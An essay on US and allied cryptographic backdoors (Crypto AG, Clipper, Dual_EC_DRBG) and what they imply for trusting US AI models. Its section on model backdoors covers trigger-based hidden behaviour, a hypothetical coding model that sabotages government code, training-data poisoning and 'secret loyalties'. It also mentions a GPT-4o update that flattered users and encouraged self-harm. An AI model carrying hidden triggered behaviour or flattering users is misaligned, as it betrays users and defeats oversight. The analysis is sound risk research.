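# American and allied precedents for covert or compelled technology backdoors, and what they imply for trust in US AI models

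## What a state backdoor is and how a state can obtain one

A backdoor is a hidden entry point or weakness in a computer system that the party who put it there knows about and the user does not. Since the 1950s the United States and its allies have obtained backdoors, some covertly and some with legal backing, and much of that history is now public. Western governments give a similar worry as a reason to limit the use of Chinese technology, because Chinese law lets the state call on Chinese companies to help with intelligence work.

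A ministry or firm that wants a capable AI model can now choose an American or a Chinese one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models that perform comparably to the leading proprietary systems. Many buyers outside China treat the American model as the safer choice. Whether the American record supports that view, and for which users and ways of running a model, depends partly on what counts as a backdoor and how states obtain one.

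### What counts as a backdoor

People in computing have never agreed on a definition of a backdoor. In *Backdoor*, the security researcher Zdziarski (2016) proposed a three-part test of intent, consent and access. Roughly, a mechanism is a backdoor only if someone intended it to be there, the owner did not agree to it, and it lets somebody in.

Two old cases show why the first two conditions are needed. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher with 64-bit keys, which became the US Data Encryption Standard. The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted 48 bits, and the parties settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise left an eavesdropper with 1/256 as many to try. This weakened the cipher, but Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, do not count it as surreptitious because anybody could see how long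 the key was. The weakness in their other case was hidden. A maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, deleted some lines from a cryptographic library after a debugging tool flagged them. As a result, from September 2006 to May 2008 the random numbers behind Debian users' keys had only 15 bits of unpredictability, or 32,768 possibilities, which a computer can try quickly. He seems to have weakened the keys by accident, but a saboteur could have made the same edit and given the same excuse.

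Schneier and colleagues also distinguish the saboteur, who adds the weakness, from the attacker, who later exploits it. The two may be the same agency or different parties.

### Five routes

Four agencies recur in this history. The NSA says it both collects signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data) and provides cybersecurity for the US government and its allies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the main US service for human sources and covert action abroad. Much like the NSA, Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) combines intelligence with the protection of information, according to GCHQ's *About us*. The predecessor of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), dates from 1946 and was under the US occupation authorities until they handed it to the German government in 1956, according to Crypto Museum's *BND*.

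Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 to review applications for intelligence surveillance, and its eleven judges almost always hear only the government's side, according to the US intelligence community's own page on the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*.

The most thorough way for a state to get a backdoor is to own the manufacturer, because an owner controls what the company ships and doesn't need a court order to do so. The CIA, for years in partnership with the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world.

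A state can also weaken a standard, the published specification that many makers follow. Companies that adopt the standard in good faith then build the weakness into their own products. The usual example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. According to Buchanan's *Nobody But Us*, the NSA put a back door into it. As Buchanan points out, this worked because companies trusted the US government's certification of algorithms, and Russia or Iran would almost certainly not be trusted in the same way.

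A state can also use legal orders, which come in two kinds. Compelled access makes a company hand over data it can already reach. Under the PRISM programme, US internet companies gave the NSA the emails, messages and files of particular targets. In such a case the user does not know about the order, but the product may have no hidden weakness and, on a strict reading of Zdziarski's test, no backdoor, though this distinction matters little to someone whose mail an agency is reading. Compelled redesign makes a company alter its product so that access becomes possible. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to do this so that it could get into a locked iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. A redesign can affect people not named in the original order, because the altered software may also work on their devices.

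Finally, a state can plant code without the maker's consent. In December 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that it had found "unauthorized code" in its own software, which ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) took as a sign that an attacker had gained access to the company's source code. Stuxnet, the malicious program that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, is a related case because it exploited existing flaws in other companies' software to turn those products against their users. A classified budget document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, also describes field operations in which agents place hardware implants or software modifications in or near a target's systems when remote access fails. The Intercept (2014) published details of a programme called TAREX, whose secret guide lists "supply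 chain-enabling" among its operations.

An agency can pursue several routes at once. *SIGINT Enabling* (2013), three pages from a secret NSA budget request, describes a project that cost $298.6 million in 2011 and for which the agency sought $254.9 million in 2013. The project's listed uses include inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems, influencing standards for public-key technology, and collecting data through "cooperative network carriers". The five routes do not quite capture this kind of cooperation, since a company may help because it wants to or because the state pays. Buchanan cites NSA documents in which the agency praises the telephone company AT&T for its "extreme willingness to help". Willing help can make any of the other methods cheaper, and it leaves no contested order for a court to examine.

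### Snowden and "nobody but us"

The public can read that budget request because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied many classified files and took them to Hong Kong in May 2013, where he met reporters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Key moments in NSA spy saga* reports that the Guardian revealed the NSA's collection of millions of Americans' telephone records on June 5, the Washington Post reported on PRISM on June 6, and Snowden's name became public on June 9. The National Whistleblower Center's *Edward Snowden* recounts that the US government charged him under the Espionage Act that month and that he fled to Russia, where he stayed. Nobody has settled how much he took. A congressional committee put it at more than 1.5 million documents, while the NSA's director at the time estimated that he had exposed between 50,000 and 200,000. By 2019 news organisations had published more than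 1,200, in whole or in part, covering bulk collection, cable tapping, work against encryption and spying on friendly governments. Some of the best-known leaks of those years, including the record showing that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, apparently came from other people, whom nobody has publicly identified.

The files also documented the NSA's reasoning about when to leave a weakness in place. An agency that both breaks and protects communications has a problem when friends and enemies use the same phones, operating systems and ciphers, because any weakness it leaves in place to use against a target also exists in its own country's systems. The NSA's answer, called "nobody but us" or NOBUS, is that a weakness is safe to leave in place if only the agency itself can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of a flaw that is useless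 without "four acres of Cray [super]computers in the basement". He argued that if no one else has that much computing power, the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get the flaw patched.

Buchanan traces American confidence on this point to several advantages: cables that cross US territory, companies that store the world's data and answer to US law, mathematical skill and computing power, and knowledge of particular flaws that an adversary is unlikely to find. With a planted backdoor, the advantage can be a secret number. Anyone may know that the backdoor exists, but only the holder of the number can use it. Schneier and colleagues call this property "control". The same assumption appears in the *SIGINT Enabling* request, which also describes consumers as adversaries: "To the consumer and other adversaries, however, the systems' security remains intact."

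NOBUS therefore combines the prediction that nobody else will find the weakness with the prediction that nobody who finds it will be able to use it, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and model backdoors

The AI models discussed here consist largely of weights, the numerical parameters that are adjusted during training and determine how a model responds. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and the customer sends in text and gets text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data, so users have the finished model but cannot reproduce it or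 see what went into it.

The operator of a hosted model can log what users type, change the model overnight, or cut a customer off. This control can also protect users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, whose released weights people were downloading more than three million times a month, because nobody can recall those copies. For a user worried about a foreign state, however, this lack of outside control is an advantage. A model running on the user's own disconnected machine produces no logs for a company to surrender, and no one abroad can alter it or switch it off.

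A downloaded model may still contain a backdoor that its developer, or someone else, put there before release. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding model that writes sound software until it recognises a US government codebase, and then introduces subtle vulnerabilities. An auditor can read the code of ordinary software, but a model's hidden behaviour is spread across billions of numbers. A tester who never hits on the trigger sees a normal model.

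There are two main ways to put a backdoor in a model. An outsider can plant text on the public internet and hope that a developer collects it for training. Banerjee and Aarne report that a single security researcher did this to DeepSeek's R1 model through public code repositories, and that in an experiment by Anthropic researchers, 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They call this method "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot know what the developer's filters will let through. The more precise way is to tamper with the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use late in training, which usually takes an insider. A state that can own, order or persuade a developer can get that access far more easily than a foreign rival can. Banerjee and Aarne also foresee "secret loyalties", in which a model serves the attacker's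 interests across many kinds of situations without a trigger, but they judged that models at the time of writing were not yet capable of this.

The kind of backdoor a user should worry about depends on how they get the model. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model can check that they have the same file, so a backdoor in it reaches every user at once, including researchers who might find it, and only the trigger can narrow its effect. The operator of a hosted model could serve one customer a different version from everyone else's, and that customer would have no file to compare. But open-weight models often pass through many intermediaries, as Casper and colleagues note, and any of them can add something harmful to a modified copy.

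None of this corresponds exactly to nationality. OpenAI has released open weights, Chinese companies run hosted services, and an American cloud company can host a Chinese model. In that last case, the US government can use legal orders to obtain what the cloud company's customers type.

### Four parts of suspicion

The claim that an American model deserves less suspicion than a Chinese one combines at least four comparisons, and they may not all favor the same model.

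One question is which of the five routes a given state has the power to use on a given maker. The obvious cases are the US government's power over American developers and the Chinese government's over Chinese ones, but such powers differ in kind, since a power to demand stored data does not let a state demand a retrained model.

A state that can obtain a backdoor may not be willing to, because states leave many of their powers unused. Evidence of willingness includes a state's budgets, its past operations, and what it stands to lose. Banerjee and Aarne list diplomatic damage and retaliation among the things that deter governments.

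The chance that a backdoor is discovered depends partly on technique and partly on people. Schneier and colleagues ask how hard a weakness is to detect, how many people must keep it secret, and whether it could pass for a mistake. The risk of exposure deters some operations, and exposure lets users repair the damage from others. Exposure also distorts the evidence. A long list of known American backdoors and a short list of Chinese ones might mean that America plants more of them or that more Americans leak, and we can't tell which from the lists alone.

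Finally, the harm depends on who the user is. A weakness planted by the NSA harms an American agency mainly if NOBUS fails and an outsider gets in, whereas a weakness planted by China is hostile from the start. For a European firm, the United States is an ally, but US surveillance law treats the firm as foreign, and the NSA has tried to collect the communications of European companies that interested it. The leaked documents also show that the NSA eavesdropped on Brazilian President Dilma Rousseff. A Brazilian ministry negotiating with Washington may be harmed more by American access to its files than by anyone else's.

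## The CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG, 1951 to 2020

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune during the Second World War, when a New York typewriter factory built about 140,000 of his M-209 cipher machines for the US Army. He later moved his business to Switzerland, which had lower taxes and fewer export restrictions than Sweden, and opened Crypto AG there in 1952. American codebreakers could read most countries' messages because most countries used his older machines, but they were already worried about his new model, the CX-52, which turned its wheels irregularly and defeated their existing methods.

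William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's, proposed that Hagelin sell his best machines only to countries Washington approved and weaker ones to everybody else, and that the United States pay him for the lost sales. The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, dates the agreement to a dinner in Washington in 1951. *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, dates it to 1953. Both dates are defensible because nobody signed anything. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, US officials turned down Friedman's first proposals, Hagelin behaved as if they had accepted, and the director of the NSA authorised a new round of talks in 1953. The CIA put the arrangement into writing in 1960, as a licensing agreement.

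### The purchase of June 1970

By the late 1960s Hagelin was nearly 80, and French and German intelligence wanted to buy his company. The CIA agreed to join the Germans on condition that they leave out the French. In June 1970 the BND bought Crypto and passed half the shares to the CIA. The Daily Herald gives the price as about $5.75 million. Crypto Museum gives it as 25 million Swiss francs, which it converts to about $7 million. The lower figure is probably right, because at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 4.3 francs to the dollar, 25 million francs was about $5.8 million.

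The CIA and the BND hid their ownership behind a chain of intermediaries. Marxer and Goop, a law firm in Liechtenstein, held the company through entities whose shares belonged to whoever had the certificates, so no register named the owners. The law firm dealt with a German trust company, which believed it was acting for a federal property office that was in fact a cover for the BND. The transfer to the CIA was made in a separate memorandum, so the trust company did not know the Americans were involved. Siemens, the German engineering firm, advised Crypto on its products and was ready to pose as the owner if anyone asked. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role.

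### How the NSA weakened the machines

A cipher machine of this kind turns a short secret key, which the sender and receiver share, into a long keystream that looks random. The sender adds the keystream to the message, and the receiver's machine produces the same keystream and subtracts it. In an electronic machine, the message and keystream are strings of ones and zeros, and the addition ignores carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. If m(i) and k(i) are the i-th bits of the message and keystream, the machine transmits c(i) = m(i) + k(i). Adding k(i) a second time restores the message.

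A truly random keystream, as long as the message and never reused, would make the cipher unbreakable. A machine can only approximate this, because its keystream follows from the key and must eventually repeat. Crypto's electronic models used shift registers, which are rows of cells holding one bit each. At every step the bits move along one place, the bit at the end becomes output, and the sum of the bits in chosen cells fills the empty cell at the other end. A 16-cell register can produce at most 65,535 (2^16 − 1) bits before it repeats. If the designer chooses those cells badly, it repeats much sooner. Real machines combined several registers to get longer and less predictable streams.

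Repetition matters because it lets an eavesdropper remove the key. If the keystream repeats every p bits, then k(i + p) = k(i), and adding two stretches of intercepted text gives

c(i) + c(i + p) = m(i) + m(i + p).

The remainder is two pieces of ordinary language added together. A codebreaker can guess a likely word in one and check whether the other then makes sense.

In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a circuit could be designed to seem to produce endless random characters while repeating often enough for the NSA's computers to break it. He first tried a version of the idea on the mechanical CX-52. According to Crypto Museum, users could set up the original machine so that its stream repeated quickly. Jenks lengthened the cycle but made the motion of the wheels predictable to someone who knew the design. Crypto advertised the result as more secure, and a customer who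 measured only the length of the cycle would not have found the weakness. The NSA later designed all the inner workings of Crypto's first electronic machine, the H-460.

The agencies still had to intercept messages and use computing time to decrypt them, although the rigged algorithms sometimes cut months of work to seconds. One voice encryptor, the CSE-280, used a cruder method that hid the key in the signal that opened each transmission. The partners required any weakness in later designs to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if somebody found it, "easily masked as implementation or human errors", in the words of the BND's internal history, quoted by the Daily Herald. The usual tests check, for example, whether ones and zeros are equally common, but a stream of bits can pass them all and still be predictable to the person who designed the algorithm.

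Any capable codebreaker who worked out these weaknesses could exploit them, because they did not depend on a secret number that only the NSA held. "Nobody but us" was therefore a poor description of this backdoor, even while the operation was succeeding. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two Crypto employees their own solution to one of the company's machines. The Argentine navy found a flaw in 1979. According to Crypto Museum, it accepted a replacement but mainly wanted to read its neighbours' messages and have Crypto keep quiet about the problem. The codebreakers of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France also exchanged the weakened algorithms through an alliance called Maximator.

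### Who bought which version, and what the agencies read

Crypto made at least two versions of its products, one secure and one that the NSA could read. The partners originally meant to sell secure machines to all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland, but the NSA repeatedly removed countries from that list, including Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Belgium. The BND objected to selling rigged machines to allies, and one of its former directors, Wolbert Smidt, later complained that the Americans wanted to treat allies the same way as Third World countries. Before the purchase, the CIA and NSA had agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different instructions for using a machine securely.

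The published counts of affected countries measure different things. The Daily Herald and Nehring (2020), in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, both say that more than 120 countries bought Crypto's equipment, a count that includes customers who received secure machines. Dobson and colleagues also count customers but say only "over sixty". Crypto Museum's target list, compiled from the leaked documents, names 62 states and the United Nations, though the museum warns that the real list is probably longer. The number of governments that unknowingly used readable machines probably lies between 62 and 120.

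By 1977 the NSA could read about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that the share would have been 29 percent or less without Crypto AG. At times, including in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. During the Camp David talks of 1978, the agency read President Anwar Sadat's communications with Cairo. Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director during the Iranian hostage crisis that began in 1979, said the agency could answer President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions roughly 85 percent of the time. In 1989, messages from the Vatican's embassy in Panama revealed that Manuel Noriega was hiding there.

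Accounts differ on how Britain got intelligence from Argentina's Crypto machines during the Falklands War in 1982. According to the CIA's history, the Reagan administration passed it to Britain. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy showed GCHQ how to break the machines itself. The agencies also learned about torture and plans for coups in South America. Nehring notes that nobody knows whether this information reached the German government or the White House.

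The Soviet Union and China, the two countries that mattered most to Washington, suspected Crypto's ties to the West and never bought from it. The operation therefore gave the Americans only indirect information about them, from what other governments wrote about dealing with them. Crypto's customers were paying for the surveillance. The company's sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and the BND delivered the CIA's share of the profits in cash in an underground car park.

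### Suspicious engineers and an arrest in Iran

Almost nobody at Crypto knew who owned it, but the better engineers kept noticing that something was wrong. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, fixed the weaknesses in the Syrian army's machines, and the company dismissed him in 1977 after the NSA found that it could no longer read Syrian messages. In 2020 he told a Swiss newspaper that he had known about the operation all along and had left for reasons of conscience. His colleague Jürg Spörndli worked out that an attacker could break a leading model with only 100 characters of known text. When Crypto hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer, in 1978, the NSA worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She soon designed an algorithm that the agency feared it could not break. Crypto made fifty machines with her design before managers stopped production, and it sold them to banks.

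The agencies needed somebody at Crypto who could overrule such people. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, and installed him as scientific adviser. He worked on the rigged algorithms with the NSA and its German counterpart and used his academic standing to reassure colleagues and customers. After the Falklands War he flew to Buenos Aires and told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler. He said their main Crypto equipment was unbreakable, and they kept buying it.

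The worst crisis began in March 1992, when Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, who knew nothing about the rigging. Iran held him for nine months and released him for $1 million, which the BND secretly supplied. Crypto then dismissed Bühler, and he took his own suspicions to the press. The Daily Herald attributes the arrest to Iran's old suspicions about the machines. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian arrested in Switzerland.

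The affair frightened the BND, which also might have to put money into a company that was no longer profitable. It agreed in 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for about $17 million and handed over the shares on June 30, 1994, which is why sources give different years for its exit.

By then much of the story was public. Bühler appeared on Swiss television in 1994, and in December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that NSA staff, one of whom it named, had visited Crypto posing as consultants. Der Spiegel followed with its own report in 1996. Crypto's management said the reports were made up. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost immediately.

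Changing supplier did not necessarily help, either. Egypt had earlier turned to an Austrian firm, Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled at the time, though it is unclear how far the BND could weaken the firm's machines. Crypto's strongest independent competitor, the Swiss firm Gretag, was the target of a smear campaign. The operation survived years of credible press reports partly because customers had no proof and partly because they had few safe alternatives.

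### The 2020 disclosure and what the Swiss knew

Crypto declined as encryption moved from special machines to ordinary software, and by the mid-1990s it needed American money to survive. In 2018 its owners split up the business and sold it. Officials estimated the price at $50 million to $70 million. The same Liechtenstein law firm handled the liquidation. Managers bought the part that served the Swiss government, and Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who says he knew nothing of the CIA, bought the international part.

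On February 11, 2020, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF of Germany and SRF of Switzerland published the story, having obtained a 96-page history that the CIA completed in 2004 and a German oral history from 2008. The CIA history called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century". Both documents present the point of view of the people who ran the operation, and the source allowed the reporters to publish only excerpts. US and German officials did not dispute that the documents were real. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, later obtained the CIA history from the Swiss intelligence service and had no doubt that it was authentic, though the committee found mistakes in it about Switzerland.

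The GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) dates Swiss suspicions to 1977, when Crypto's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and planted weaknesses in its exports. Army specialists did not obtain a suitable machine, from a neighbouring country, until 1982. They found that its circuits did not match its documentation but could neither prove nor rule out tampering. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler again, along with 20 other people connected with the company. They traced the ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital but could get no further.

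Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto, yet it told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company. It wanted to read messages encrypted on the weak machines too, and eventually did so with American consent. The service kept this from every defence minister until 2019. The GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto did.

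Swiss scholars disagree about whether the Crypto AG operation broke the law of neutrality. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, an expert in international law, who sees a clear violation, and the political scientist Laurent Goetschel, who thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. The inquiry found that the intelligence service knew but ministers did not, so the answer under Goetschel's test is unclear.

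Swiss neutrality guaranteed foreign buyers very little. Crypto AG's factory was in Switzerland, but buyers were misled about who controlled the company. The GPDel points out that foreign agencies may want a Swiss company as cover because other states trust Switzerland. It also found that Swiss law still allows Swiss intelligence to use such a company jointly with a foreign agency to spy abroad.

Buying from a Swiss company did not always protect Swiss customers either. All the checks that the inquiry reviewed indicated that Crypto had sold them secure machines, but a second Swiss manufacturer had supplied insecure ones to the federal government and two large companies. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that SRF identified this manufacturer as Omnisec, whose customers included the Swiss intelligence services and the bank UBS. It helped that the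 government had its own specialists, who could inspect equipment, repair it and influence its design, whereas most of Crypto's customers had to rely on the company's reputation. The inquiry therefore recommended having both independent expertise and a domestic supplier with proven Swiss ownership.

### ANOM, 2018 to 2021

The FBI used the same basic method against organised crime. In 2018, after the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, which sold encrypted phones to criminals, an informant offered it control of a new phone called ANOM. The FBI developed the business with the Australian Federal Police, and the informant supplied the phones to distributors whom criminals already trusted. ANOM's software secretly attached a key to every message, so the police could decrypt a copy without breaking a cipher. This method was closer to the CSE-280 than to Crypto's subtler algorithms.

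By June 2021, when the police ended and announced the ANOM operation, they had distributed about 12,000 phones to more than 300 criminal groups in over 100 countries and collected 27 million messages. They reported more than 800 arrests. The CIA kept its ownership of Crypto secret for almost fifty years, while the FBI always expected to reveal ANOM to prosecute its users. ANOM also had much narrower targets, since the police sold the phones to suspected criminals rather than to governments. But in both operations the seller itself deceived the users, and the FBI made a similar exception for its own country by arranging not to collect messages from phones in the United States.

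## A weakened random-number standard, 1993 to 2015

In April 1993 the US government publicly proposed a backdoor called the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but the government kept copies of the keys so that officials could decrypt the calls, an arrangement known as key escrow. American law treated encryption products as munitions, and companies could not expect a licence to export products with strong encryption. The government offered an exception for products that used Clipper.

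*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes the mechanism, which Blaze studied as a researcher at AT&T. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies each held a share of it that was useless without the other. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, the key for that call encrypted under the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. Officials who intercepted the call could look up the serial number, combine the two shares and recover the key for the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip was designed not to decrypt without a valid one. But it didn't have the sender's secret key, so it could test only the checksum. Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 (2^16) attempts, and then make calls that officials could not decrypt.

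Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his discovery. Criminals had little reason to buy a phone that the government had promised to tap, a database of everyone's keys would attract thieves, and the scheme needed special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. Only AT&T brought out a full product. It had planned an ordinary encrypted phone until the government persuaded it to switch to Clipper and agreed in return to buy a significant number of the phones at more than $1,000 each. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* also lists legal challenges to the export rules, conflict with Congress and the industry's fear of losing foreign sales as causes of the failure, but notes that scholars have done little to weigh the causes against each other. The government had abandoned Clipper by 1996, according to Heninger's *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors*, and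 it relaxed the export rules a few years later.

Buyers could refuse the Clipper chip because they knew it gave the government a way to decrypt their communications. In the early 2000s, the NSA brought standards bodies a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose design also allowed for a backdoor key, but nobody told its users.

### Why predictable random numbers break encryption

An encryption key has to be a number that nobody can guess. A computer collects a small amount of unpredictable data, called a seed, from its surroundings, and a pseudorandom generator expands the seed into as many random-looking numbers as the software needs. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages, however strong the cipher is.

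Some of a random-number generator's output is public. When a browser connects to a website using TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, each side first sends the other some unencrypted random numbers, so that no two connections are alike. The same generator then supplies the secret numbers that the two sides use to make their encryption key. A generator is therefore safe only if its earlier output reveals nothing about its later output.

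### The algorithm and its spare key

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, here the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. A rule for adding points combines any two of them into a third. Adding n copies of a point Q gives nQ. This is quick to compute, but on a curve of the size the standard uses, no publicly known method can feasibly recover n from Q and nQ.

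The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state. Writing x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A, each step is

s' = x(sP), output = x(s'Q) without its first 16 bits.

The following state will be x(s'P). On the standard's smallest curve an x-coordinate is 32 bytes long, so each step releases 30 bytes.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. If they can find the point s'Q, they can multiply it by d:

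d(s'Q) = s'(dQ) = s'P.

The x-coordinate of this point is the generator's next state, which lets them compute everything the generator will produce from then on.

Finding s'Q is easy because the output contains nearly all of its x-coordinate. An eavesdropper tries all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits. About half correspond to no point on the curve. The others correspond to two points each, but both lead to the same next state, so about 32,768 candidates remain. The eavesdropper multiplies each by d, computes the next output, and keeps the candidate whose output matches the next intercepted bytes.

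A small example shows the whole attack. Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 and the point Q = (5, 1). The multiples of Q repeat after 19 steps, and kQ has the same x-coordinate as (19 − k)Q, so nine values are enough:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(kQ) | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

The designer secretly picks d = 6 and publishes P = 6Q = (16, 13). A user starts with the seed 8. The first state is the x-coordinate of 8P = 48Q = 10Q, which is 7. The x-coordinate of 7Q is 0, or 00000 in five binary digits, and dropping the first two digits leaves an output of 0. The next state is the x-coordinate of 7P = 42Q = 4Q, which is 3. The x-coordinate of 3Q is 10, or 01010, and dropping the first two digits leaves 010, an output of 2.

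An eavesdropper who knows d sees 0 and then 2. The first x-coordinate must have been 0, 8 or 16, and no point on the curve has x = 8. If it was 0, the point was (0, 6) or its mirror image, and multiplying by 6 gives a point with x = 3. If it was 16, the same step gives x = 6. A state of 3 produces the output 2 and a state of 6 produces 0, so the state must be 3. The eavesdropper can now compute the next state, x(3P) = x(18Q) = 5, and use it to predict the next output. Since x(5Q) is 9, or 01001 in binary, dropping the top two bits gives an output of 1.

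In this example anyone could find d by trying every possibility, but on the real curve there are roughly 2^256 possibilities. Someone who picks d first and uses it to compute P from Q, or Q from P, doesn't need to search. A designer can prove they don't know d by deriving Q from a public phrase with a scrambling function, since they then can't control how Q relates to P.

### How the NSA brought it into three standards

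The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body, began work on a random-number standard for banks in about 1998. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, later developed a version for federal agencies. Private companies around the world also follow NIST's standards. Kelsey, one of the NIST standard's two named authors, said in a 2013 presentation, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that NIST and the NSA did most of the work on both standards, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. Kelsey confirmed that P and Q came from the algorithm's designers at the NSA.

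*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how Dual_EC_DRBG entered a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In 2003, 19 of 24 voting countries approved an ISO draft without the algorithm. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG with the NSA's elliptic-curve points. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005, and NIST published its own in June 2006.

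People involved had noticed the problem by then. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson where Q came from. Johnson, who worked for the security company Entrust and had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". The attack requires that private key. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q in a more neutral way and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had missed the significance of this.

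In January 2005 two employees of the Canadian company Certicom, Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, applied for a patent that described the backdoor, ways to use it for key escrow on web traffic, and ways to close it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the attack to ANSI the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. The committee didn't think the threat was real, but it added a procedure for generating other points. NIST allowed this too, but its text advised against using other points, and a separate rule denied federal certification to products that did. A vendor who wanted to sell to the US government therefore had to use the NSA's points. Kelsey knew of nobody who had used the alternative.

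NIST had another reason to reject the algorithm. In 2006, cryptographers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that its output was slightly biased because it dropped too few bits. Dropping many more would have removed most of the bias and also closed the backdoor, because an eavesdropper would have had too many missing bits to guess. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

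A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor more reliable. The 2006 version let software mix extra input, such as the time, into the state s' before multiplying it by P. An eavesdropper who knew s'P but not s' often could not predict later output, even if the extra input was easy to guess. The revised version first replaced s' with x(s'P), which the eavesdropper did know, and mixed in the input afterwards. NIST's stated purpose was to protect earlier output if somebody stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out a simpler change that would have protected that output better without helping an eavesdropper.

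### Warnings and the payment to RSA

Most cryptographers first heard of the problem in August 2007, when two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, gave a short talk at a conference in California. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, they reported that they had replaced Q with a point of their own, and that in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. In November the security expert Bruce Schneier advised Wired readers never to use the algorithm. NIST told him it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, and kept the standard.

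Dual_EC_DRBG was also hundreds of times slower than the alternatives, and cryptographers wrongly assumed that nobody was using it. More than 50 certified products and software modules included it, though many probably never ran it. RSA Security, one of the best-known companies in the field, had made it the default in its BSAFE software library in 2004, and other companies built BSAFE into their own products.

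In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make the algorithm the default in BSAFE. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, replied two months later that the company's market for encryption tools had shrunk mostly to the federal government and its suppliers, and that the default helped RSA meet certification requirements. This explains why RSA would offer the algorithm, but not why it would make it the default. NIST's standard approved three faster generators, any of which could have met the requirements, and RSA made its choice two years before NIST issued the standard. RSA may have expected the standard and wanted to please its largest customer. It could have done so without knowing about a backdoor, and no public evidence shows that it knew of one.

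### The Bullrun documents

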